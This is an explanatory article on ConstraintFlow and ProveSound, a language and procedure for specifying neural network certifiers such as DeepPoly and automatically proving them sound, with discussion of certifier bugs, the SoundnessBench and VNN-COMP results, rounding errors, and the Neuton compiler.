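# ConstraintFlow: a language for writing neural network certifiers and proving them sound

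## What a neural network certifier does and how it can be wrong

A neural network certifier is a program that proves that a trained network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in some region. Engineers want such proofs for networks used in cars or medical care, where a small disturbance of the input can badly change the output. But a certifier can itself have mistakes in its mathematics or its code. ConstraintFlow is a small programming language for writing a certifier's mathematics in a few dozen lines. A companion procedure, ProveSound, automatically checks whether that mathematics is right. Much of the literature calls certifiers "verifiers", but using "certify" for networks and "verify" for certifiers avoids confusing the two levels.

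### Networks and robustness

*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) treats a deep neural network (DNN) as a directed graph without loops. Each vertex is a neuron, which holds a number, and each non-zero weight is an edge. A neuron gets its value from an operation on the neurons that feed into it. An affine operation adds a constant to a weighted sum of them. ReLU (rectified linear unit) takes a single neuron x and returns max(x, 0), so negative values become zero. In an image classifier, the first neurons hold the brightness of the pixels and the last ones hold a score for each class. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

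The property that people most often want to prove is robustness. Take an image x₀ that the network correctly puts in class y, and let every pixel move by up to a small amount ε. The network is robust at x₀ if

f_y(x) − f_i(x) > 0 for every other class i and every image x in that box,

where f_i(x) is the score of class i. The box contains infinitely many points, so testing cannot cover it. Attack algorithms search the box for a failing input, typically by following the slope of the scores downhill. Finding one settles the question, but finding none proves nothing. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, give an idea of how much an attack can miss. They trained small networks, with at most 75 input numbers, to misclassify one chosen point in each of a set of boxes. Of these points, 206 escaped an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and a second battery of attacks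 as well. In the two networks where they measured it, the failing points lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from an input that the network classifies correctly.

### Computing with bounds

Many certifiers use abstract interpretation, which computes with constraints that enclose all possible values instead of with the values themselves. If one neuron lies between −1 and 2 and another between 0 and 1, their sum lies between −1 and 3. A neuron's abstract shape is the record of bounds that the certifier keeps for it. An abstract transformer is the rule that computes a neuron's shape from the shapes of its inputs, and a certifier needs one for each operation in the network. Once the bounds reach the output layer, the certifier checks whether they imply the property.

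All of this is worthless unless the bounds really do enclose the values. Write c for a set of values that can enter an operation f, a for the bounds that the certifier holds on them, and γ(a) for the set of all values that those bounds allow. The transformer for f, written f#, is sound if for every a and every c

if c ⊆ γ(a), then f(c) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

A transformer is sound if, whenever the old bounds contain every value that goes into the operation, the new bounds contain every value that comes out. Each operation's output bounds are the next operation's input bounds, so a certifier whose transformers are all sound keeps every actual value within its bounds through to the output.

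Soundness differs from precision, which is how tight the bounds are. A sound certifier with loose bounds will often fail to prove properties that are true, but an unsound one can certify properties that are false.

DeepPoly, a widely used certifier from 2019, has an abstract shape with four bounds for each neuron n. Two are numbers, with l ≤ n ≤ u. The other two, L and U, are polyhedral expressions, each a constant plus a weighted sum of other neurons, with L ≤ n ≤ U. The expressions record how neurons depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both equal the same input x, which ranges from −1 to 2. Their difference is always zero, but intervals alone only show that it lies between −3 and 3. With the expressions, the certifier can substitute x for both neurons and find that the difference is zero.

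For an affine neuron, L and U are both the exact weighted sum. DeepPoly computes the number u by backsubstitution. It replaces each neuron in the sum with its own bound, then replaces the neurons in that bound with theirs, and so on back to the input layer, where it substitutes the numerical limits of the inputs.

ReLU is harder because its graph has a kink. In the version of the rule that Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2024) give in *ConstraintFlow*, there are three cases. If the input x is certainly positive, the output takes over all its bounds. If x is certainly negative, all four bounds are zero. If x could be either, both lower bounds are zero, the upper number stays at u, and the upper expression is the line

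U = (u / (u − l)) · x − (u · l) / (u − l).

This line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph over the interval from l to u. ReLU bends upwards, so a straight line between two points of its graph never dips below it, and the bound is sound. For an input between −1 and 2, the line is (2/3)x + 2/3. It is exact at both ends but too high in between, because a straight line can't follow the kink in ReLU. At x = 0, for example, the upper bound is 2/3 but the true output is 0.

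### One wrong sign

Because l is negative in the third case, the constant at the end of the formula is positive despite the minus sign before it, so it is easy to get the sign wrong. If someone writes (2/3)x − 2/3 for the same input, the "upper bound" at x = 2 is 2/3, while the neuron's real value is 2.

Now suppose the network ends in a neuron z that copies the ReLU output, and the property to prove is that z never exceeds 1. Backsubstitution replaces z by the ReLU neuron, the ReLU neuron by its faulty upper line, and x by its largest value, 2. This gives an upper bound of 2/3 for z, so the certifier reports a proof, even though the input x = 2 gives z = 2. The ReLU neuron's numerical bound u = 2 is still correct, but it does not prevent the error because backsubstitution uses the expression U instead.

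A single test at x = 2 would expose this mistake. But many tests can miss a mistake in a rarely used case of a long rule, or one that excludes only a small fraction of the true values.

### Errors of design, code and rounding

The wrong sign is a design error if it is in the published rule, and a coding error if a programmer introduced it while implementing a correct rule. Even if the rule and the code are both correct, a certifier can be wrong because computers round numbers.

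Singh and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that unsound mathematical logic in a certifier's design leads to incorrect results, and they note that the usual safeguard is a manual proof by an expert. There is little evidence that published designs often contain such errors. Most of the failures recorded by test suites and competitions came from code or rounding, or have no published diagnosis. The labour of manual proofs is at least as strong a reason to check designs automatically, because it limits certifier development to a small group of people.

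The evidence for code is much better, though getting it took some ingenuity because benchmarks usually don't come with known correct answers. When one certifier reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the proof is valid. Zhou and colleagues give an example from the 2023 round of VNN-COMP, the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The tool Marabou certified every property in a set of vision transformers, and no entrant could refute any of them. Marabou's answers later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

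SoundnessBench provides known answers for such cases. For each of 26 networks, Zhou and colleagues drew ten random inputs, placed a counterexample near the edge of the box around each, and trained the network with two goals. The first is to misclassify the planted points by only a small margin, since a large one would make them easy for attacks to find. The second, adversarial training, is to correctly classify perturbed inputs found by attacks, including those from the last 300 rounds of training. The benchmark also includes ten ordinary inputs per network, so that developers cannot assume that every property is false. The team discarded the planted points that strong attacks could find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples, and any tool that certifies a box containing one of them is wrong.

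Three well-known tools have certified false properties. In one network with an average-pooling layer, which replaces each small window of an image by its mean, α,β-CROWN certified all nine false properties in one search mode and six in the other. NeuralSAT certified nine in one mode and three in the other. Both tools compute their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which returned wrong bounds without warning unless the pooling window moved by its own width. The developers have since fixed the fault. Comparing the two tools would have revealed little, since the shared library led both to the same false answer. The 2023 version of Marabou certified 29 of the 30 false properties in one network with the tanh activation and two vision transformers. Its developers suspect the link to the optimisation package Gurobi, but the cause remains unknown. A fourth tool, PyRAT, and the 2024 version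 of Marabou made no such errors, though neither supports the transformers.

The competition provides a broader count. It awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. The figures below cover the main tracks of the last two rounds and come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

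| Tool | Incorrect, 2025 (no tolerance) | Incorrect, 2025 (tolerance of 10⁻⁶) | Incorrect, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agate | not entered | not entered | 955 |
| SuperSimple | not entered | not entered | 14 |
| ACT | not entered | not entered | 10 |

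These numbers include both false proofs and alleged violations for which a tool supplied no valid counterexample. Agate's 955 are probably of the second kind, because it is an early prototype that got no credit for any violation, and on most benchmarks it drew penalties without certifying anything. Benchmarks with known answers are more informative. On a set of 100 networks that encode logic puzzles with known solutions, SuperSimple drew 14 penalties in 2026 and CORA drew one. On the competition's own version of SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT drew eight and α,β-CROWN drew one, although the α,β-CROWN team had proposed that benchmark. Still, that was α,β-CROWN's only error in the main track, where it settled 3,164 properties. The runner-up, Vibecheck, whose programmers left much of the coding to an AI model, made no errors.

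The two columns for 2025 describe the same answers and differ only in how strictly the organisers replayed the counterexamples, yet the total goes from 62 to 495. Kaulen and colleagues had found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample can violate a property on one machine but not on another. Under the strict replay, α,β-CROWN got credit for refuting 647 of the 1,080 properties in a text-classifier benchmark, which leaves 433 that could be true, yet SobolBox got credit for certifying 795. Since 2026, the organisers have required a counterexample to meet the input limits exactly. One that violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ still earns its points but no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

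Rounding also undermines certifiers in a more basic way, because most soundness proofs assume that networks compute with exact real numbers, while real networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after nearly every step. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, distinguishes rounding in the network's execution from rounding in the certifier's own calculation. Murray tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that uses exact fractions to avoid rounding in its own calculation, and whose code comes with a machine-checked proof. It computes how fast the gap between two scores can change as the input moves, and certifies an input if the gap is too large to close within the permitted distance. The method is cautious, so one might have expected its safety margin to cover the network's rounding errors.

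Rounding errors can make a certifier issue false certificates. Murray found some for all three networks tried, at first only for perturbations of about a millionth or less, which are too small to matter. A search of the test images found none at the usual perturbation sizes. Murray then altered a network that reads handwritten digits, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in floating point, adding such a large number rounds away the small digits that carry the signal. The altered network was still right on 98.33% of test images, against 98.40% before, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found a permitted perturbation that changes the answer. For a similarly altered network on colour photographs, Murray found such perturbations for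 370 images, or 7.9% of those certified. So rounding looks like a minor worry for a user who trained the network, but a serious one for a user who got it from an untrusted supplier.

Other methods can also be sound for the network as a mathematical function but unsound for the network as a given machine runs it. An attacker can build a network whose behavior changes with the order or precision of the machine's arithmetic, and such networks have misled well-known certifiers.

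### Remedies

The traditional remedy is to prove on paper that each abstract transformer is sound. The proof covers the design for all networks, but writing it requires an expert, every new certifier needs a new proof, and the proof does not cover the thousands of lines of code that implement the design.

Test suites can catch errors of any origin, but only if one of the tests triggers them. SoundnessBench uses planted properties that are known to be false. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, instead built networks that are robust by construction. In one design, the first stage computes t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β) for each input number x. This equals the constant t whenever x lies between α and β, as it does for all permitted inputs, so no permitted change affects the rest of the network, however large and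 complicated. Their suite revealed several problems with numerical tolerances and a coding bug in popular certifiers. It cannot expose a false proof, because "certified" is the right answer on every instance. SoundnessBench can, so the two suites complement each other.

Another approach is to check each of the certifier's answers. The certifier outputs a proof with each answer, and a small independent program checks the proof. In 2025, researchers presented such a checker, written in the theorem prover Imandra, for Marabou's proofs. A good checker catches a false proof whether the error was in the certifier's design or in its code. But the proof and check must be repeated for every answer, and Zhou and colleagues note that proof production is tied to a specific certifier and does not help with most others. The organisers of VNN-COMP list requiring a proof for every certified property as a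 longer-term goal.

Tobler and colleagues took the most thorough approach and formally verified the implementation of a single certifier. Their proof covers both its design and its code, but assumes that the network computes in real arithmetic. Murray removes this assumption with a machine-checked theory of rounding errors, but nobody has formally verified the separate Python program that applies the theory.

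ConstraintFlow verifies a certifier's mathematical design and automates the proof that experts now write by hand. ProveSound checks each transformer once, and the result holds for networks of any architecture, within bounds on the size of the operations and expressions that the check considers. This approach needed a new language because existing certifier libraries mix their mathematics with pointer arithmetic and other machinery, and somebody would have to extract it before using general program verification tools. The check does not cover rounding or coding faults like the one in auto_LiRPA.

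Avaljot Singh, Yasmin Sarita, Charith Mendis and Gagandeep Singh developed ConstraintFlow and ProveSound at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Gagandeep Singh had earlier helped create DeepPoly and ERAN. ERAN is one of the libraries whose complexity ConstraintFlow is meant to avoid.

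## How a certifier is written in ConstraintFlow

A ConstraintFlow program declares the bounds a certifier keeps for each neuron, gives the rules that compute them, and sets the order in which the certifier visits the neurons. The standard example in the papers on the language is DeepPoly, whose specification fits on a page.

### The shape and the types

The program opens with the abstract shape:

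`Def shape as (Real l, Real u, PolyExp L, PolyExp U)`

This declaration names DeepPoly's four bounds and gives their types. In braces after it, the programmer writes what each bound means: `curr[l] <= curr`, `curr[u] >= curr`, and the same two conditions for `L` and `U`. Here `curr` is the neuron the certifier is working on, and the square brackets select one of its fields. These conditions define soundness for this certifier and are exactly what ProveSound tries to prove, so a field without a condition could hold any value.

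Besides numbers and truth values, the language has types for writing certifiers. A `Neuron` is a neuron of the network. A `PolyExp` is a polyhedral expression, such as 3 + 4x₁ − x₂. A `SymExp` is a symbolic expression, which has the same form but uses noise variables, each ranging over [−1, 1], in place of neurons. A `Ct` is a constraint, such as 3 + 4x₁ ≤ x₂. The language needs `Ct` because neurons have no fixed values while a certifier runs, so comparing two polyhedral expressions gives a condition on the neurons instead of true or false. The certifier can store this condition and use it later.

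The usual libraries store a polyhedral expression as a large array that code accesses through pointers, which are memory addresses. In a March 2024 preprint, Singh and colleagues warned that pointer arithmetic makes it harder to keep a certifier sound. ConstraintFlow has no pointers. The programmer adds two polyhedral expressions with a plus sign, without managing their storage. Functions return values and never alter stored data, so a person or a verification tool can work out what a line computes without tracking changes in memory.

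### The transformers

The next block defines an abstract transformer for each network operation. Each transformer returns four expressions, which become the new `l`, `u`, `L` and `U`. It can refer to `curr` and to `prev`, the neurons that feed into `curr`. `prev` is a single neuron for ReLU and a list of neurons for an affine operation.

The ReLU transformer has the three cases of DeepPoly's rule. It separates them with the notation `a ? b : c`, which means b if a is true and c otherwise. In the first case, `prev[l] > 0`, it returns `(prev[l], prev[u], prev, prev)`. The last two entries are the input neuron itself, used as a polyhedral expression.

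For an affine neuron, both polyhedral bounds are the exact weighted sum, written `prev.dot(curr[w]) + curr[b]`, where `w` holds the neuron's weights and `b` its constant. The two numerical bounds are harder to compute because they require backsubstitution.

Neither transformer specifies layer sizes or the number of layers, so the same code applies to every affine or ReLU neuron in any network.

### Map and traverse

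The `map` construct applies a function to each neuron in an expression, together with the neuron's coefficient, and adds up the results and the expression's constant. DeepPoly uses it to turn an expression into a number. For an upper bound, the function is

`(c >= 0) ? (c * n[u]) : (c * n[l])`

where n is the neuron and c its coefficient. The function has to test the sign because a term with a negative coefficient is largest when the neuron is smallest. Suppose that x₅ and x₆ both lie between 0 and 2. Then mapping this function over 2x₅ − 3x₆ + 1 gives 2·2 − 3·0 + 1 = 5. A second function, `replace_upper`, is the same except that it uses `U` and `L` in place of `u` and `l`, so it produces a new expression instead of a number.

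Backsubstitution repeats this replacement until only input neurons are left. In most languages a programmer would write a loop for it. But the number of rounds depends on the network, which the certifier's author does not know, and a verification tool cannot step through a loop of unknown length. A general loop might also never end. ConstraintFlow therefore has no general loops. It has `traverse`, which applies `map` again and again while moving through the network. For the upper bound, DeepPoly uses

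`e.traverse(backward, priority, false, replace_upper){e >= n}`

where e is the expression and n is the neuron that it bounds. In the version of the language that Singh and colleagues formalised in 2025, the arguments come in this order:

- The direction is backward, towards the inputs, or forward.
- The priority function gives each neuron a number, and each step replaces the neurons with the highest number. DeepPoly uses the layer number, so the latest layer goes first.
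- The stopping function is true for neurons that `traverse` should leave alone. In DeepPoly it is always false, so the traversal continues to the input layer.
- The replacement function works as it does in `map`.
- The invariant, in braces, is a condition that the programmer expects to hold before and after every step. Here it states that e is never smaller than n. ProveSound checks the invariant instead of running the loop.

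Each step of the traversal changes only the terms of the expression that contain the chosen neurons. After the traversal, a final `map` turns the expression into a number.

A small network shows what this achieves. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let

x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂,
x₅ = ReLU(x₃) and x₆ = ReLU(x₄),
x₇ = x₅ + x₆.

Both x₃ and x₄ range from −2 to 2. The ReLU transformer therefore gives x₅ and x₆ the numerical bounds 0 and 2, and the upper lines x₅ ≤ x₃/2 + 1 and x₆ ≤ x₄/2 + 1. The traversal for x₇ then goes as follows.

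| Stage | Upper expression for x₇ | Upper bound if the certifier converts it to a number here |
|---|---|---|
| Start | x₅ + x₆ | 4 |
| After replacing x₅ and x₆ | x₃/2 + x₄/2 + 2 | 4 |
| After replacing x₃ and x₄ | x₁ + 2 | 3 |

Intervals alone give an upper bound of 4 on x₇, which would require x₃ and x₄ both to equal 2. For that, x₂ would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but intervals cannot express this conflict. Backsubstitution gives 3 because x₂ cancels in the last step. The true maximum is 2, and the remaining gap comes from the ReLU lines. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for instance, x₅ and x₆ are both 1, but the lines allow 1.5 for each.

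The priority function matters when a network has connections that skip layers. Suppose another neuron computes x₈ = x₇ − x₅. This equals x₆, so it is at most 2. If `traverse` replaces x₇ first, the two copies of x₅ cancel and the bound comes out at 2. If it replaces x₅ first, the lower bound x₅ ≥ 0 removes that term, and the bound on x₇ alone gives 3. Singh and colleagues noted in their 2024 conference paper that breadth-first traversal, which goes layer by layer, can be more precise than depth-first, though depth-first leaves more room for parallel computation.

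### Flow

The program ends with `Flow(forward, -priority, false, DeepPoly)`. The call's arguments are a direction, a priority function, a stopping function and the set of transformers to apply. The minus sign puts the earliest layers first, so that a neuron's inputs already have bounds when the certifier reaches it. At each neuron, `Flow` applies the transformer that matches the neuron's operation.

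The transformers do not depend on this order, so ProveSound can check each one without considering it. A different order may loosen the bounds, but it cannot make sound transformers unsound. A program can also contain several flows. Vegas, a certifier from 2022, first runs forward with DeepPoly's transformers and then backward from the outputs with a second set. For example, if the later layers imply that a ReLU neuron's output is at most 1, the backward pass limits its input to at most 1 too.

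### Symbolic expressions and solvers

Some certifiers use symbolic expressions instead of polyhedral ones. DeepZ, from 2018, keeps two numerical bounds and a symbolic expression `Z` for each neuron. Its shape includes the condition `curr <> curr[Z]`, which means that for every value the neuron can take, some choice of the noise variables makes `Z` equal to that value. For a neuron between 0 and 2, `Z` could be 1 + ε, where ε is a new noise variable that the programmer creates by writing `sym`.

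Symbolic expressions can record how neurons depend on each other, because several neurons can share a noise variable. In the small network, let x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂. Then x₃ + x₄ = (ε₁ + ε₂) + (ε₁ − ε₂) = 2ε₁, which lies between −2 and 2, whereas intervals would give −4 to 4.

Other certifiers use an outside optimisation program for part of the work. They call it with `solver(minimize, e1, e2)`, which returns the smallest value of e1 under the constraints e2, or with a matching form for the largest value. RefineZono, for example, adds a field of type `Ct` to its shape. For an input that could be positive or negative, its ReLU transformer stores the exact relation in this field: either the input is at most zero and the output is zero, or the input is positive and the output equals it. With such relations for both ReLU neurons, the equations for x₃ and x₄, and the input limits, a solver would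 find that the true maximum of x₇ is 2. These calls need more computation as networks grow. ProveSound also cannot examine the outside program and assumes that its answer is a valid bound. It would therefore miss a fault in the solver or in the link to it, such as the link fault that Marabou's developers suspect.

### New certifiers from small edits

A certifier's author often wants to trade some precision for speed, or the reverse. In a large library, this can mean rewriting much of the code, and the original soundness proof may no longer apply. Singh and colleagues designed four certifiers in 2025 to show what such changes look like in ConstraintFlow.

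BALANCE Cert reduces DeepPoly's computation by stopping the traversal two layers back. The main edit is to replace `false` in `traverse` with a function that tests the layer number. Stopping early can make bounds much less precise. In the small network, the traversal for x₇ would stop at x₃/2 + x₄/2 + 2, and the bound would be 4, no better than with intervals. BALANCE Cert also has a rule for ReLU neurons whose input x could be positive or negative. Both 0 and x are valid lower bounds on the output, and it uses x if the positive part of the input's range is longer than the negative part, and 0 otherwise.

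Its third change is to max-pooling, which returns the largest of several inputs. If one input's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others, that input must be the largest, and DeepPoly uses it as both polyhedral bounds. BALANCE Cert also does this when the lower bound equals the highest of those upper bounds. For inputs in [0, 1], [1, 2] and [2, 3], DeepPoly uses the number 2 as the lower bound, while BALANCE Cert uses the third neuron itself, which is more precise.

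REUSE Cert adds two polyhedral fields to the shape, which store bounds already traced back to earlier layers. In the small network, the stored upper bounds for x₅ and x₆ would be (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding them gives an upper bound of x₁ + 2 for x₇ without any traversal. But stored bounds can give looser results. For x₈ = x₇ − x₅, the stored bound on x₇ no longer contains x₅, so the x₅ terms can't cancel and the upper bound is 3 instead of 2. The design allows a return to `traverse` when the stored bounds are too loose. The published listing doesn't include this choice. It fills the new fields but still calls `traverse` for both numerical bounds of every affine neuron, so as printed it would save no time.

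SymPoly generalises the lower bound for ReLU. For any c between 0 and 1, the line c·x is a valid lower bound because it is at most x when x is positive and at most 0 when x is negative. DeepPoly and similar certifiers usually set c to 0 or 1 by a rule of thumb. SymPoly writes the coefficient as `(1+sym)/2`, where `sym` ranges from −1 to 1, so one proof covers every c from 0 to 1. Each use of `sym` creates a new variable, so every neuron can have its own coefficient. A program could then search for the best coefficients, and every candidate would be sound. The earlier certifier α-CROWN uses a similar idea, but its coefficients are ordinary numbers tuned by gradient descent.

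PolyZ keeps DeepPoly's four bounds and adds DeepZ's symbolic expression. For an affine neuron, it computes each numerical bound by backsubstitution and again from the symbolic expression, then keeps the tighter result. This is sound because both results are valid, and the bound it keeps is never looser than the one from backsubstitution alone. The full listing again differs from the design. It compares backsubstitution with plain intervals instead, so the symbolic expression never tightens a numerical bound.

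These differences between description and code do not make the certifiers unsound, but anyone who wants the promised speed or precision should first read the code, which is short enough to read in minutes.

### What the type system guarantees

ConstraintFlow type-checks a program before running or verifying it. A `PolyExp` field accepts a number or a single neuron, since each is a simple case of a weighted sum, but a `Real` field does not accept a `PolyExp`. For example, if the programmer forgets the final `map` after a traversal, the result is still a `PolyExp`, and storing it in the `Real` field `u` is a type error.

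Singh and colleagues proved that any program passing these checks terminates on every finite network, and that each expression in it produces a value of the expected type. A function cannot run forever by calling itself, because the checker processes its body before making its name available, but the proof is harder for `traverse`.

For that case, the neurons that `traverse` still has to deal with can be encoded as a binary number with one digit per neuron, ordered from the outputs on the left to the inputs on the right. A digit is 1 if its neuron is waiting and 0 otherwise. When the traversal for x₇ starts, x₅ and x₆ are waiting, so the number is 0110000, or 48. Replacing them with x₃ and x₄ lowers it to 12, and the next step lowers it to 3. Each step of a backward traversal removes a neuron and adds only earlier ones, whose digits together are worth less than the digit removed. The number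 therefore falls at every step, and since it cannot fall below zero, the traversal must end.

This guarantee is much weaker than soundness. The fields `l` and `u` have the same type, so the checker would accept a program that swaps them. It would also accept the wrong sign in the ReLU line, and it doesn't catch arithmetic errors. In the DeepPoly program printed in the main text, an input fixed at exactly zero satisfies neither `prev[l] > 0` nor `prev[u] < 0`, so it reaches the third case, which divides by u − l, in this case zero. The longer listings in the paper's appendix avoid this by testing for "at least zero" and "at most zero" instead.

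### From a student poster to a formal language

Avaljot Singh presented ConstraintFlow as a student poster at PLDI 2023, a programming languages conference. The language was the first step toward a compiler that would generate fast certifier code for different hardware. The poster already stated theorems about types and verification. The four-author preprint of March 2024 had a type system and an operational semantics, which defines what each construct computes.

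In the October 2024 version for the Static Analysis Symposium, Singh and colleagues called the design preliminary and listed formal semantics and a compiler as future work. The 2025 paper supplied a full grammar, the type system and the semantics. The DeepPoly program barely changed between the two versions, so the 2025 paper mostly formalized an existing language. Some older notation remains in the 2025 appendix, which uses `Float` for `Real` and `ZonoExp` for `SymExp`, and passes `true` to `traverse` where the main text passes `false`.

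The symposium paper also contains the best-known claim for the language, that DeepPoly takes 13 lines in ConstraintFlow but thousands of lines of C in the existing implementation. The exact count matters little, since the 2025 paper spreads nearly the same program over 20 lines. More importantly, the two programs did different jobs. The C code computes bounds for real networks and has to manage memory and run fast. Nobody could run the 13 lines, which covered only affine and ReLU operations.

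Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) note in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* that, with ConstraintFlow alone, users still had to write the executable program by hand. Their compiler, Neuton, now generates that program. In 2024, the comparison fairly measured how much text a person had to read to check DeepPoly's mathematics, but it greatly overstated how much writing ConstraintFlow saved anyone who needed a working certifier.

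## What has been verified, run and generated

For their 2025 paper, Singh and colleagues wrote six established certifiers in ConstraintFlow and ran ProveSound on their rules. The six are DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefineZono, Vegas, IBP (interval bound propagation, which keeps only two numbers for each neuron) and Hybrid Zonotope, which uses symbolic expressions. The results for DeepPoly also apply to CROWN, which uses the same kind of bounds. All of the rules passed, as did those of the new designs BALANCE Cert, REUSE Cert, SymPoly and PolyZ. The tests ran on an Intel i9-11900H laptop processor with 64 GB of memory.

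### How long the checks take

ProveSound took less than a second to verify 21 of the 30 rules for operations on one or two neurons. DeepPoly's ReLU rule took 1.5 seconds, and the slowest, RefineZono's rule for multiplying two neurons, took 17 seconds.

Affine and pooling operations can have any number of inputs, so ProveSound verifies their rules only up to chosen limits on the number of inputs to an operation and the number of terms in an expression. Singh and colleagues set both limits to 2,048 for affine rules and 10 for pooling, based on the sizes that existing certifiers handle. ProveSound turns each rule into logical formulas, and a program called an SMT solver either proves that no values can break the rule or finds a counterexample. The table gives the solver's time in seconds for a correct rule and for a version with a planted bug.

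| Certifier | Affine, correct | Affine, bug | Max-pooling, correct | Max-pooling, bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly / CROWN | 890 | 10 | 197 | 1,396 |
| DeepZ | 855 | 833 | 365 | 1,781 |
| IBP | 541 | 184 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| RefineZono | 330 | 153 | 376 | 1,452 |
| Vegas (backward pass) | 25.4 | 25.9 | no rule exists | no rule exists |
| Hybrid Zonotope | built from simpler rules | built from simpler rules | 10.6 | 2.9 |

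DeepPoly's affine rule is the slowest to verify because it uses `traverse`, which means ProveSound also has to prove the loop's invariant. The max-pooling rules of DeepZ and RefineZono are slow to verify because of the `<>` condition, which requires a suitable choice of noise variables for every value of the neuron.

Fifteen minutes is not long for a check that an author runs once per rule. It's also an improvement on the 1,773 seconds that Singh and colleagues needed in 2024 for DeepPoly's affine rule, with the same limits and the same model of processor. But the time for the ReLU rule rose from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds.

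The 2025 paper also plots the time for affine rules as the limits grow from 32 to 8,192. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has over 64 million weights, and existing certifiers rarely handle anything larger. The network can have any number of such layers.

The paper lists only 1.9 seconds for BALANCE Cert's affine rule and 2.8 seconds for REUSE Cert's. These figures don't show that the rules are hundreds of times easier to verify than DeepPoly's, because the paper doesn't state the limits for these runs and the numbers are doubtful. All 18 figures for the two certifiers' affine, max-pooling and ReLU rules are the same as those given in another table for three different operations.

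That other table covers five activation functions that, according to Singh and colleagues, existing certifiers did not support: ReLU6, absolute value, HardSigmoid, HardTanh and HardSwish. ProveSound verified rules for all five in eight certifiers, and none took more than six seconds. Some of these rules are very loose, but they pass because they are sound. HardSwish, which multiplies x by a factor that rises from 0 at x = −3 to 1 at x = 3, has a minimum of −3/8. For inputs between 1 and 2, its outputs lie between 2/3 and 5/3, but the DeepPoly rule in the paper gives −3/8 as the lower bound.

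### Planted bugs

In 2024, Singh and colleagues tested whether ProveSound catches mistakes by making random edits to rules that were correct. They replaced an operator with a similar one (+ with −, or max with min), a field with another of the same type (`l` with `u`), a function with another that takes the same arguments, or one neuron with another (`prev` with `curr`). The wrong sign in the ReLU line is one such edit. ProveSound detected the bugs in every operation they tried.

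Singh and colleagues had also proved a theorem that ProveSound's method never accepts an unsound rule within its limits. The test therefore mainly shows that the program behaves as the theorem says, and how long the program takes to refute a faulty rule.

The experiments also provide little evidence of how often real certifiers contain such errors. All of these bugs were planted, and the established certifiers passed when Singh and colleagues wrote them in ConstraintFlow. Those passes are good evidence that the designs are sound, but a released tool's code can differ from the specification written for a test.

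In the 2025 figures from Singh and colleagues, ProveSound took 197 seconds to verify the correct version of DeepPoly's max-pooling rule and 1,396 seconds to refute the faulty one. The pattern is the same for DeepZ and RefineZono. These figures contradict their 2024 claim that, for affine and pooling rules, finding a bug always takes less time than verifying the correct rule because a single counterexample is enough. The solver still has to find that counterexample. If ProveSound has been checking a pooling rule for ten minutes, its author therefore can't tell whether the rule is wrong or just slow to verify.

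### From one neuron to a whole layer

Before Neuton, nobody could run these specifications on a real network. A ConstraintFlow rule describes one neuron, but a layer can have thousands, and processing them one at a time would be far too slow. Fast certifiers process a whole layer at once using tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions.

The one-neuron rule does not specify how to line up these arrays. Suppose a program multiplies the list (10, 100) into a table with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Laying the list along each row gives (10, 200) and (30, 400), while laying it down each column gives (10, 20) and (300, 400). Both run without an error. Tensor libraries such as PyTorch apply a fixed default, and if it doesn't match the rule's meaning, the certifier can compute unsound bounds.

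Neuton works out the right alignment from the specification, in a step that Singh and colleagues call shape analysis. For each expression, the compiler records the shape of the data that the program must store and how many times the program must repeat that data along each dimension to cover the layer. When a rule combines two expressions, the compiler compares these records and inserts the missing repetitions. A `map` adds a dimension that the program must later sum over. The compiler tracks these dimensions on a stack, so the program sums over the right one even if one `map` contains another.

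One step of backsubstitution shows what comes out. Take a layer of m neurons in a network of n, and for simplicity use only lower bounds. The layer's expressions form an m × n table V of coefficients, with one row per neuron. The lower bounds of all the neurons in the network form an n × n table L. After the step, the coefficient of neuron z in the expression for neuron x is

Σ_y V[x, y] · L[y, z].

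A literal translation copies both tables into m × n × n arrays, multiplies them entry by entry and sums over y. With 500 neurons in a network of 3,000, each array would have 4.5 billion entries. Neuton replaces these steps with one matrix multiplication. It also stores only the blocks of a table that differ from a default value, since a bound usually involves neurons from only a few layers. Without these two optimisations, the compiled certifiers ran 30 times slower on average.

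### What the compiler's proof covers

Singh and colleagues prove that the compiled tensor operations give each neuron in a layer the same result as the one-neuron rules. If ProveSound has verified the rules, the tensor operations are therefore also sound. The proof covers the shape analysis, the rewriting into faster operations and the storage format.

The proof requires every function passed to `map` to return zero when the coefficient is zero, because the tensor program applies the function to every neuron in the network, including those that don't appear in the expression. DeepPoly's functions meet this condition because they multiply the coefficient by a bound. The proof also assumes that each call to the tensor library computes the right operation, and nobody has formally verified the Python and PyTorch code.

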